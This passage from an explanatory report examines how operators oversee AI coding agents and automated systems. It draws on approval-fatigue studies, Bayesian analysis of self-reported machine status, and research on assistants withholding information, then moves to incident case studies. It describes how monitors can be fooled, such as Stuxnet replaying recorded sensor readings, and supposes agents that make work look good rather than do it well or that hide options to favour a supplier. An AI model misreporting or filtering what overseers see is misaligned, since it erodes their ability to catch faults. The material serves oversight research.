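Usage records show a similar difference between plans and individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Plans leave more room for differences of taste, so the gap overstates how much more carefully users check plans, but it is consistent with the interviews and the Cline study.

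#### How approval changes with experience

People who have used an agent more tend to let it act without approval more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of Claude Code records. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have partly replaced approving actions in advance with intervening when something looks wrong, which works only for problems they notice in time. Experience may not explain all of the difference, because people who stay with a tool for 750 sessions may have been more comfortable with it from the start.

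People's own accounts also support this, though less strongly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners after interviewing 18 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, while 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Most adjusted their effort to the risk, with 76.6% saying they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Repeated approval is weak evidence of trust because it may reflect fatigue, which is why Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat it as a sign of what users want.

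*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), a survey of agent users and non-users, found that trust rose with use, but not steeply. This may be because people who trust agents use them more. Some engineers also seem to stay wary. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which followed engineers over time, participants said at both points of the study that they oversaw their tools sceptically. These were self-reports, however, and people who approve prompts by reflex may not realise it.

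*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) avoids that difficulty by using records of what reviewers did. It follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The typical agent-written change had not become smaller, which the paper treats as a sign that the work had not become easier to review. It attributes the shift to habit under a growing workload.

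The records could also mean that reviewers learned which jobs an agent does well and assigned it more suitable ones, in which case a higher approval rate and fewer comments would be appropriate. The size of a change is little evidence of its quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found the shift in approvals but not the predicted decline in the language of reviews, which is also some reason for caution. Moray and Inagaki would point out that nobody can tell complacency from good calibration in such data without knowing how many of the approved changes were bad.

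#### An experiment with planted commands

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

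Research on complacency would predict the fall from 17% to 5%. But testers who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt, which would exaggerate the effect of repetition. The early figure is more striking, because people missed five out of six dangerous commands before a long session could have reduced their attention. They may have already developed the habit of clicking through prompts in their own work.

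The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so these rates may be lower than in ordinary use. Anthropic also had a reason to publish them, because it was arguing for replacing most prompts with a classifier (an automatic check on each action), which blocked 89% of the same commands. The experiment is still the strongest evidence here that approval can fall below any reasonable standard, because each tester faced a command that a careful reader should have rejected.

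#### Prompts that tell the user too little

Fatigue only partly explains careless approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, some of them among those 80, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a prompt may show a routine-looking command to run a script but not what the script will do to the files, so even a user who reads every word could approve it. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they cannot show how often either problem leads to damage.

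Operators who check one part of a system's work carefully may not check the rest as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Code review cannot make up for this, because an action such as reading a password file may leave no trace in the code.

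Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. The knowledge probably did not make them careless, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more freely. The result suggests that hearing about other people's failures is a poor substitute for finding errors in one's own agent's work, which requires the checking that these developers had cut back.

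## What an operator can learn when the machine is the only source

Even an operator who reads every report carefully can learn only so much about a machine if all the reports come from that machine. At the pumping station, the operator has only the controller's one-word report each shift. Probability theory shows the most that anyone could learn from those words, because it describes an operator with perfect attention and arithmetic. That maximum depends largely on what a broken machine would report.

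### A monitor that may be dead

The earlier figures for the station assumed a working controller. Suppose instead there is a 1% chance that its fault monitor failed before the first shift, and that a failed monitor always reports "normal". Suppose also that faults occur independently from shift to shift. The operator then receives 100 "normal" reports in a row.

A working monitor reports "fault" in 4.84% of shifts (1.9% real faults and 2.94% false alarms) and "normal" in the other 95.16%. Its chance of producing 100 "normal" reports in a row is therefore

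0.9516¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0070

or about 1 in 143. A dead monitor is certain to produce the same run, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a dead monitor is about 143. The starting odds were 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 143 gives 143 to 99, which is a probability of about 59%.

Counting stations gives the same answer. Among 100,000 such stations, 1,000 have dead monitors, and all of these show the unbroken run. About 694 of the 99,000 working monitors show it by chance. Dead monitors therefore account for 1,000 of the 1,694 stations with an unbroken run, or 59%.

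A long run of "normal" reports should lower this operator's trust in the monitor. A "normal" report leaves about a 0.1% chance of a fault if the monitor is working, but the chance stays at 2% if the monitor is dead, because the report then carries no information. Weighting these cases by their probabilities, 41% and 59%, gives a 1.2% chance of a fault at the hundredth "normal" report, almost twelve times what the operator would believe by assuming the monitor works.

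The probability of a dead monitor is much lower if a working monitor never gives false alarms. A working monitor then reports "fault" in only 1.9% of shifts, so its chance of giving 100 "normal" reports in a row is 0.981¹⁰⁰, or about 0.147. The likelihood ratio falls to 6.8, which makes the odds of a dead monitor 6.8 to 99, or a probability of about 6%.

| Consecutive "normal" reports | Chance the monitor is dead, if a working one gives false alarms | Chance the monitor is dead, if a working one never does |
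|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 10.8% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 59% | 6.4% |
| 200 | 99.5% | 32% |

False alarms waste the crew's time, but any "fault" report, true or false, shows that the monitor is not stuck on "normal". A very accurate monitor on a very reliable pump is harder to tell from a stuck monitor, because both report "normal" nearly all the time.

These figures also depend on the 1% starting chance, which the operator cannot learn from the reports. If only one monitor in a thousand were dead at the start, 100 "normal" reports would raise the chance that the monitor is dead to 12.5% rather than 59%.

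### Failures that look like normal service

A broken monitor need not fall silent. Suppose it ignores the gauge and reports "fault" at random in 4.84% of shifts. A controller that lost its gauge and replayed last year's reports would come close to this. Each "fault" report is now exactly as probable from a broken monitor as from a working one, and so is each "normal" report. Every likelihood ratio is 1, and the calculation becomes

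(1 ÷ 99) × 1 × 1 × 1 × … = 1 ÷ 99

The chance of a broken monitor stays at 1% after a hundred reports or a million.

Statisticians call two hypotheses observationally equivalent if they give the same probability to everything an observer might see. As *Hypothesis Testing over Observable Regimes in Singular Models* (2026) explains, data can distinguish between probability distributions, but not between different causes that produce the same distribution. So if two hypotheses predict the same displays, seeing more displays will not help an operator tell them apart.

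Disagreements between operators can therefore last indefinitely. Suppose one operator starts with a 1% chance that the monitor is an imitator of this kind and a colleague starts with 50%. After ten years of identical reports, neither has a reason to change that estimate. When the next "fault" report arrives, the first operator puts the chance of a real fault at 39% and the second at 21%. A crew's visit to the pump would give them evidence from outside the controller that could settle the disagreement.

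The rule covers only perfect imitation, but imperfect imitation can also take a long time to detect. If the broken monitor reported "fault" in 4% of shifts instead of 4.84%, it would typically take more than 5,000 shifts, or about five years at three shifts a day, to change the odds by a factor of 99.

The operator may not know the station's error rates either. *A general theory of identification* (2020) separates the question of how to learn from data from the question of what the data can teach. It defines an identification region as the set of values that fit both the data and the assumptions. At the station, a long record tells the operator that 4.84% of reports are "fault", and so that

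fault rate × detection rate + (1 − fault rate) × false-alarm rate = 0.0484

Many combinations satisfy this equation. The pump might never fail, in which case every alarm is false. It might fail in 4.84% of shifts and have a perfect monitor. It might also fail in 10% of shifts, with a monitor that never gives a false alarm but misses more than half of the faults. Without further assumptions, the reports are compatible with any fault rate. If the operator also knows, from tests separate from the reports, that the detection rate is 95% and the false-alarm rate is 3%, the equation has only one solution, a fault rate of 2%.

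### Knowing the reporting policy

Those two rates describe the controller's reporting policy. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows what a person can infer from knowing such a policy. In its model, a person and an AI assistant act in a world that each sees only in part. They want the same outcome, but only the person knows exactly what it is. The assistant's actions can change both the world and what the person observes.

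The first result is that a person who knows the assistant's policy and how the world works can form calibrated beliefs about the state of the world, meaning that events given a probability of 59% happen 59% of the time. The proof treats the assistant as one more piece of equipment between the world and the person. Once its behaviour is part of the model, the person can apply ordinary probability to whatever appears on the display. If the policy changes between rounds, the person also needs to know the initial policy and the rule by which it changes.

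This remains true when the assistant withholds information. Suppose the pumping station's designers want to save on crew visits and program the controller to replace half of its "fault" reports, chosen at random, with "normal". Over 10,000 shifts, it would send 9,758 "normal" reports, 105 of which would hide a fault. An operator who knows about the change will correctly put the chance of a fault after a "normal" report at 1.1%. An operator who doesn't know will still put it at 0.1%. Because such withholding misleads only an operator who doesn't know about it, Emmons and colleagues call it "interference" rather than deception.

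An operator who doesn't know the machine's policy can assign a probability to each policy it might have, and revise those probabilities as reports arrive. The resulting beliefs are calibrated if the starting probabilities were. The dead-monitor calculation is an example, with two possible policies and starting probabilities of 99% and 1%. The 1% belief about the perfect imitator is also calibrated, since one station in a hundred has such a monitor, but it doesn't help the operator find out which one.

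The proof doesn't depend on the machine's objective. An operator who knew the machine's policy could interpret its reports correctly even if its objective were quite different from the operator's, though the reports might contain very little information.

### Whether people use what they know

Knowing the rule behind a display is useful only if people apply it. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, tested this with students at the University of Valencia. Each student had a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, all equally likely. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, showed every red one, and showed each blue one with a 10% probability. A machine that reported all of its successes and a tenth of its failures would follow the same rule. Even if the urn held only 10 red balls, about half of the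 balls shown would be red.

The students guessed how many balls were red. Those who knew the rule for hiding draws chose the highest number 31.3% of the time, close to the correct share of one third. A second group, who knew that some draws were hidden but not which ones, chose it 53.1% of the time, and a third group, who had no hint that anything was hidden, chose it 56.6% of the time. Knowing the exact rule therefore largely removed the bias, while a warning that draws were hidden hardly helped. All three groups were about equally confident, and their confidence grew with each round, even though many students in the last two groups saw almost nothing but red balls from urns that could be at most 60% red.

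In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. After seeing one number, they guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, but often left out those on the other side. Enke made sure participants understood this selection rule.

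Suppose a participant sees 130, guesses "above", and is then shown 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130. The two hidden numbers must be below 100, so they average 70, and the best estimate for all six is 110. Many participants ignored the hidden numbers and gave the equivalent of 130. They did this more often when the calculation was more complicated, even if the hidden numbers were no harder to work out. An on-screen reminder to consider what they could not see reduced the error by about half.

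Together, the two experiments suggest that people can correct for a simple reporting policy if they know it exactly, but often forget to when they are busy with the rest of the problem. Operators are usually busy, and their machines' reporting policies are more complicated than the ones in the experiments. But an operator may work with one machine for years, while the participants had about an hour.

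### Calibrated but poorly informed

Correct beliefs can still be vague. For example, a weather forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day will be perfectly calibrated. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) compares such a forecaster with an ideal one who makes full use of current conditions. The two are equally calibrated and differ only in how much information their forecasts use, which statisticians call sharpness or refinement. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out that sharper forecasts let people fit their decisions more closely to their needs.

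At the pumping station, an operator who ignored the controller and put the chance of a fault at 2% in every shift would be calibrated, and so would one who put it at 39% after a "fault" report and 0.1% after a "normal" one. Suppose each could send out a crew 484 times over 10,000 shifts. The first would have to choose shifts at random and would find about 10 faults, while the second would find 190.

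The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, can be used to compare the two operators. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a fault and 0 for no fault, so a lower score is better. The operator who always says 2% scores 0.0196, and the one who uses the reports scores 0.0125. The score penalizes both poor calibration and lack of sharpness. Both operators are well calibrated, so the whole difference comes from sharpness, which is much like resolution in an operator's trust.

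Emmons and colleagues compare signals using an idea from the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is at least as informative as another if a person could produce the second from the first without knowing anything more about the world. The station's original reports are more informative than the version that hides half of the "fault" reports, because an operator with the originals could toss a coin for each "fault" report and cross it out if the coin landed heads. An operator with only the censored reports could not restore the missing ones.

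Blackwell's theorem, as stated in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows why this ordering of signals matters. One signal is at least as informative as another if and only if everyone who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule will do at least as well with it, whatever their prior beliefs and goals.

Many pairs of signals can't be ranked this way. Suppose a new monitor caught 99% of faults but gave false alarms in 10% of fault-free shifts, while the existing one catches 95% and gives false alarms in 3%. Neither would be more informative than the other. An operator most worried about missing a fault might prefer the new monitor, while an operator with few crews might prefer the existing one.

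### When a helpful machine withholds information

Emmons and colleagues show that a machine acting in the operator's interests may still withhold information when it has something to convey and no other way to convey it, although Blackwell's theorem might suggest that it never would. They define an action as interfering with observation if it gives the operator a less informative signal than another action that would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

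The paper's main example involves ten versions of a software package. Only some are available, and only some of those work with the person's other software. The person asks for a list of available versions and will install one. The assistant knows which versions are compatible, but it can only remove entries from the list, not send a message. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions, so that whatever the person picks will work. If six versions are available and two are compatible, this raises the success rate of someone choosing blindly from a third to 100%.

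Each removal on its own destroys information, but a person who knows that the system removes incompatible versions can infer that every version still listed is compatible. But they can't tell whether a missing version is incompatible or unavailable. Neither the full list nor the filtered one is more informative in Blackwell's sense, though the filtered one contains what this person needs.

Emmons and colleagues prove three theorems about when interference is unnecessary. Each assumes that the person and the machine have the same goals, and shows only that at least one best pair of strategies avoids interference.

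- If the machine knows nothing that the person couldn't work out from their own observations, it never needs to take an interfering action.
- If the machine can send the person unlimited messages at no cost, it never needs to take an interfering action either. In the software example, it could show the full list and say which versions are compatible.
- With no such conditions, the machine may have to hide individual items, but it never needs a reporting policy that is less informative as a whole than another with the same effects.

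The reasoning behind all three is that a person with a more informative signal can always ignore part of it and so do at least as well as before. In another of their examples, an assistant installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation fails half the time. Running an experiment afterwards gains 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a log, the person should not run the experiment, since it would lose 0.5 on average. With a log, the person runs it only after a success and gains 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though this reveals its failures.

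A machine that shares its operator's goals might even show the operator something false. Emmons and colleagues imagine an assistant that will later have to choose between two types of computer for someone whose preference it doesn't know. The person is now choosing between two computers of the same type, so the choice wouldn't reveal that preference. The assistant can learn it by making one of the computers look like the other type, which makes the present choice slightly worse. If the person and the assistant can communicate freely, the assistant no longer has this reason to interfere, because the person can simply state the preference.

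### Short reports for fallible readers

Shorter reports can also help people who make mistakes. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better setting is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual says which setting is better and by how much, and a short summary says only which is better. A perfect reader would choose correctly with either document.

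The model assumes that people are more likely to make mistakes when the options are close in value. Specifically, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of β times its expected value, where a higher β means a more reliable reader. With β equal to 1, the manual's reader chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. The average result is

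½ × 7 × 0.999 + ½ × 1 × 0.731 ≈ 3.86

The reader of the summary knows only that the better setting is worth 4 on average. The reader chooses that setting 98.2% of the time and gets an average result of 3.93.

The summary's gain over the manual is less than 2%, and it depends on the reader. With β at 0.1, which describes someone choosing almost at random, the manual gives 2.60 and the summary 2.39. When the summary does better, it is because its reader never learns that the choice is sometimes unimportant. Being quicker to read plays no part, since the formula has no term for the manual's length.

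Experiments with people give mixed results. In *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), 149 loan specialists approved or denied applications with help from an AI model. They were 4 percentage points more accurate and about 7% faster when the display showed only whether the model's score was above 50% than when it showed the score itself. According to the paper's theory, a perfect Bayesian reader would have done best with the full score.

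Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found no such benefit when members of the public checked facts. Estimated accuracy was 73.5% when people saw the AI's full probability, 73.2% when they saw one of only three levels, and 67.3% with no AI assessment. A second experiment found no detectable difference between the first two. The results probably differ from those for the loan specialists because the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, so departing from its advice tended to be a mistake, whereas the fact-checkers could look things up. Even so, the fact-checkers gave too much weight to their own information and would have done better to follow the AI when it was confident.

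These experiments suggest that a simpler report can help, or at least do little harm, but only with carefully chosen cutoffs. Dreyfuss and Hoong also tried cutoffs of 30% and 70%, and both gave worse results than 50%.

### How far real operators meet the assumptions

The theorems describe situations that few operators are in. A machine that controls the display nearly always has information the operator doesn't, so the first theorem rarely applies. Communication is never effortless either. Emmons and colleagues point out that messages take up a person's time and that there are sometimes misunderstandings between people and machines. They therefore expect interference to matter in practice even where an assistant can send text. The engineers who stopped following the Cline agent's output, for example, already had plenty of messages, and more would not have helped.

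Assuming that the machine shares its user's goals is an even stronger assumption, since it may have learned to make its work look good rather than to do it well. This is hard for a user to notice. Someone who installs a version from the filtered list will soon find out whether it works, but not whether the hidden versions would have worked too. If the assistant had hidden half of the compatible versions to favour one supplier, the installed version would still work and the user would have no reason to suspect anything. Emmons and colleagues suggest that designers tell users when a system has hidden something and let them override it, so that users could examine the missing entries.

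Operators sometimes know the reporting policy. The manual for a pressure alarm may give its threshold, and a technician can test it. An AI agent's policy is harder to know because it comes from training rather than a written rule, and it may change when the developer releases a new version. The result for changing policies would then apply only if users knew how each update alters what the agent reports.

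An operator who doesn't know the policy needs good starting probabilities instead. For a common type of monitor, these could come from technicians who have opened many and counted how many were dead. A new kind of machine has no such record, and its own reports cannot replace one.

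## Four cases in which the display hid the true state

Real operators, like the imaginary ones in the last section, have relied on displays without knowing the rules behind them. Investigators and analysts have documented four cases in detail: the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and the Stuxnet attack on an Iranian uranium plant. For each case, this section describes what was true, what the machine had detected, what the operators saw, what other evidence they had, and why that evidence did not correct their beliefs.

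### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the water that cooled the reactor's core began to drain away.

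The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that an indicator light in the control room led the operators to believe the valve had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators relied on it and, according to the commission, "did not heed other indications".

According to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of the reactor cooling system's capacity, escaped through the valve and another outlet.

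The light would have looked the same whether the valve had closed or jammed, because the control system sent the signal in either case. The likelihood ratio for closed versus jammed was therefore 1, so the light was evidence about the electrical command but not about the valve's position. Operators could easily overlook the difference, since the two agree whenever the valve works.

The plant had added the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, but the light could not show whether that had happened again. The commission found that the light contributed to the confusion.

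Other instruments gave signs of a leak. BTW Media lists an unusually hot drain pipe, rising radiation in the containment building, water collecting in the building's sump and falling pressure in the cooling system. The operators had not learned to interpret such signs together. The commission found that they had never been specifically trained on the dangers of saturation, the condition in which water is hot enough to boil at its current pressure. The company that ran the plant believed saturation had occurred in the incident a year before, but had not stressed the hazard to its operators.

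The operators also missed two lights that were correct. Physics Today quotes the commission's account of an operator who saw, 14 seconds into the accident, that the emergency feedwater pumps were running. The operator did not notice two lights showing that closed valves were blocking the emergency feedwater lines. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valves and open them.

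Other investigations had blamed the accident on operator error, because the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The commission agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the cooling on. But it argued that operator error did not explain the fundamental causes, which included whatever had confused the operators.

### Royal Majesty

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At about 10:25 the next evening it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, some 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

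About 52 minutes after departure, a loose cable to the ship's GPS antenna interrupted the satellite signal. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. The autopilot steered by these estimates and so no longer corrected for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west-southwest. The error grew by an average of about half a mile an hour, so the position on the display never jumped.

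The receiver had detected the problem, and it signalled it in four ways:

- It gave a series of chirps lasting one second in total.
- It displayed "SOL" (no valid satellite solution) and "DR" (dead reckoning) in small letters on its own screen, which was in the chart room behind the main console.
- It marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid.
- It closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

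A different manufacturer made the autopilot, and its designers had not programmed it to check whether data was marked "invalid". They expected a GPS receiver without satellite data to send blank fields, stop transmitting or repeat the same position. The map on the radar screen therefore kept showing the ship close to its planned track, with no sign that the position was now an estimate.

#### Checks that shared the fault

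The ship had other checks on its position, but several depended on the same equipment. One alarm would sound if the receiver's position differed from the autopilot's dead reckoning by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, both calculations used the same heading and speed, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent. The captain required the officers to plot the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the chart agreed with the map.

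The loose cable made the map, the alarm and the hourly plots useless as checks on one another. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or shared flaw disables several supposedly separate checks.

The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which calculated its position from radio stations on land. Near the American coast, the officers could expect it to agree with the GPS to within about 500 metres. After the grounding it showed the ship's true position, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had malfunctioned during the voyage. The second officer regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed and did not compare the two. The chief officer testified to comparing them at 5 and 6 p.m. and finding them about a mile apart. This is hard to reconcile with an error that had probably passed ten miles by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking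 the two systems.

A printed log on the bridge also contained evidence of the fault. Its course readings came from the GPS, and from about 1:12 p.m. on the first day they alternated between 197 and 0 degrees while the ship was steering about 336. Investigators later used these entries to work out when the signal had failed.

#### How the officers explained away the evidence

As the ship approached land, the officers interpreted new evidence to fit the map. At about 6:45 p.m. the chief officer saw a radar target where and when the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes should have appeared. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the first. Glare from the setting sun prevented a visual check, and the chief officer thought the GPS made one unnecessary.

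The second officer, who took over at 8 p.m., never saw the next buoy but told the master that it had been sighted. The officer later explained that the GPS had shown the ship on track and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. The master had tried to check the display by asking a person, but the answer was based on the same display.

Lookouts reported a yellow light, several high red lights and, shortly before the grounding, blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on them. A depth alarm could have given perhaps 40 minutes' warning, but someone had left it on its harbour setting of zero instead of the usual 3 metres.

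The officers had reason to trust the GPS, which had worked well for more than three years. Its earlier faults had made the radar map jump and usually set off the position alarm, so a steady map and a silent alarm seemed to mean the signal was good. The NTSB cites a 1980 warning by Wiener and Curry that people may come to depend on a backup alarm and stop watching the main instrument. It also cites the 1993 experiments on complacency by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh.

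The NTSB states that the crew failed to detect the wrong course for more than 34 hours, about the length of the whole voyage. But in the board's timeline, the grounding came about 33 and a half hours after the first loss of signal.

### Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. In March 2019, another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The second crash led to the grounding of the aircraft type, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

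Both aircraft had a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, seemed too steep. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on only one. If that sensor read too high, MCAS could push the nose down when the actual angle was normal.

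Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, published the official report on the Lion Air crash, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). DW reports that the investigators found that a sensor supplying data to the system had been badly calibrated during maintenance.

#### The missing alert

An alert called "AOA DISAGREE" should have warned pilots when the two sensors' readings differed, which could have revealed the problem. But Boeing had not enabled the alert correctly during development, according to KNKT's list of contributing factors, which World of Aviation reproduces.

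The US House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee investigated the missing alert further and found that it did not work on 80% of MAX jets, HeraldNet's *Lawmakers rip Boeing and FAA for roles in flawed Max* reports. Boeing had prepared a notice about it for customers but never sent it. The alert was supposed to be a standard feature of the certified aircraft, according to Business Jet Traveler.

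A working alert might not have saved the Lion Air flight. It would have shown that the sensors disagreed, but not which was wrong or that MCAS depended on one of them. Boeing said that pilots did not need the alert to fly the aircraft, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. KNKT objected that crews could not document the miscalibrated sensor without the alert. DW reports that the investigators also thought Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after faults on earlier flights. The alert might have helped most before the final flight, by giving mechanics a reason to examine the sensor.

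#### What the pilots could work out

The Lion Air pilots could feel the nose going down, but Boeing had not told them about MCAS, the automatic function responsible. According to the KNKT factors listed in World of Aviation, the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training made it harder for crews to respond correctly. The pilots did have other clues, since KNKT's flight-recorder data show that the left and right instruments gave different speeds and altitudes. Those differences suggested a faulty sensor but did not show that an automatic function was using it to move the tail.

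The pilots also had little time to work this out. According to Business Jet Traveler, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, whereas federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four. KNKT found that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond followed industry guidelines but were wrong.

The lack of disclosure explains less about the Ethiopian crash. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin for flight crews and sent messages to airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive. MCAS was public knowledge by March 2019, but it relied on a single sensor. A pilot who knew about it still had to recognise the problem and respond in time.

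### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware that attacked industrial controllers, the small computers that run valves and motors, at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered it in 2010. The plant enriched uranium in centrifuges, which contain fast-spinning rotors, arranged in groups of 164 called cascades.

Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, an analysis of the code and the plant, describes two separate attacks. Only the earlier one, which targeted gas pressure, replayed a recording of the sensor readings inside the controller. Popular accounts often describe a single attack that replayed normal readings while it made the centrifuges spin too fast.

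#### A recording of normal pressure

*Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) reports that someone submitted the earlier version of Stuxnet to a malware scanning service in November 2007. According to Langner, no antivirus company understood it at the time. The code placed itself between the plant's equipment and the controller's normal program. When an attack began, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop. The control-room screens and any alarm software would have received these readings as if they were live.

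Meanwhile the malware closed valves so that gas kept entering the centrifuges but could not leave, and the pressure rose. It also altered the calibration of the pressure controllers so that any pressure would register as normal and the exhaust valves would stay shut. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* reports that the attack aimed for five times the normal operating pressure and could wait up to two hours for the pressure to change. In two hours, the loop would repeat about 340 times. The code also blocked operators from moving the valves.

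A recording like this is harder to notice than a dead sensor, which may show zero, an impossible value or a perfectly flat line, and may contradict the sensors around it. The recording was made from real readings, so it had their small fluctuations. The malware also recorded the controller's inputs together, so they would agree with one another. A single glance at the screen would therefore give almost no evidence of the attack, as with the imitating monitor in the previous section.

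The imitation wasn't perfect, because real readings don't repeat exactly every 21 seconds or stay the same when an operator tries to move a valve. But an operator would have had to look for these signs, and methods for detecting replayed readings must compare them with something an attacker cannot predict or control.

#### A speed that never seemed to change

The later version, found in 2010, attacked the rotors, which normally spun at 63,000 revolutions per minute. The malware raised their speed to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop and then sped them up again, which took 50 minutes. A rotor can break as it passes through certain speeds that make it vibrate.

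Analysts disagree about how the malware hid this. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* states that it played recorded speeds back to the plant's monitoring software. Langner argues that no recording was necessary because the malware stopped the controller's normal program during the attack, which would have left the speeds in the controller's memory at their last normal values. They may disagree partly because Symantec describes a software library on a Windows computer, while Langner describes code on the controller.

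On either account, a screen that took its data from the controller would have shown normal speeds. A frozen speed reading was enough because the rotors normally ran at a constant speed. A frozen pressure reading would have looked more suspicious because pressure fluctuates. But Langner cautions that the plant may not have used this monitoring software for the rotors.

Engineers who inspected the controller could also have been misled. According to Symantec, if they used an infected computer to read the altered code, the malware would show them a clean copy.

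#### Why other evidence may not have exposed the attack

Sound was evidence independent of the display. Langner argues that experienced staff should have heard at least 164 centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again, if they had taken off their protective headsets. The older boiler operators whom Zuboff interviewed would have understood this kind of evidence.

Broken centrifuges were also evidence of sabotage, but this type often broke anyway. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* cites officials who put the failure rate at up to 10% a year. At that rate, six cascades would lose about eight centrifuges in an ordinary month, so a few extra failures would not have pointed to sabotage. Langner notes that the control screens often showed centrifuges that the protection system had shut off, and that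 the staff probably saw this as normal.

How much damage Stuxnet caused remains uncertain. The institute reports that a major problem affected at least 11 cascades between November 2009 and late January 2010. But Langner points out that nobody knows how many controllers the malware infected, and that the plant's problems in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. The code shows what the attackers tried to do and hide, but not what the operators saw or thought.

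### How the four failures differ

The correct information was lost at a different point in each case.

| Case | What misled the operators | Where the correct information was |
|---|---|---|
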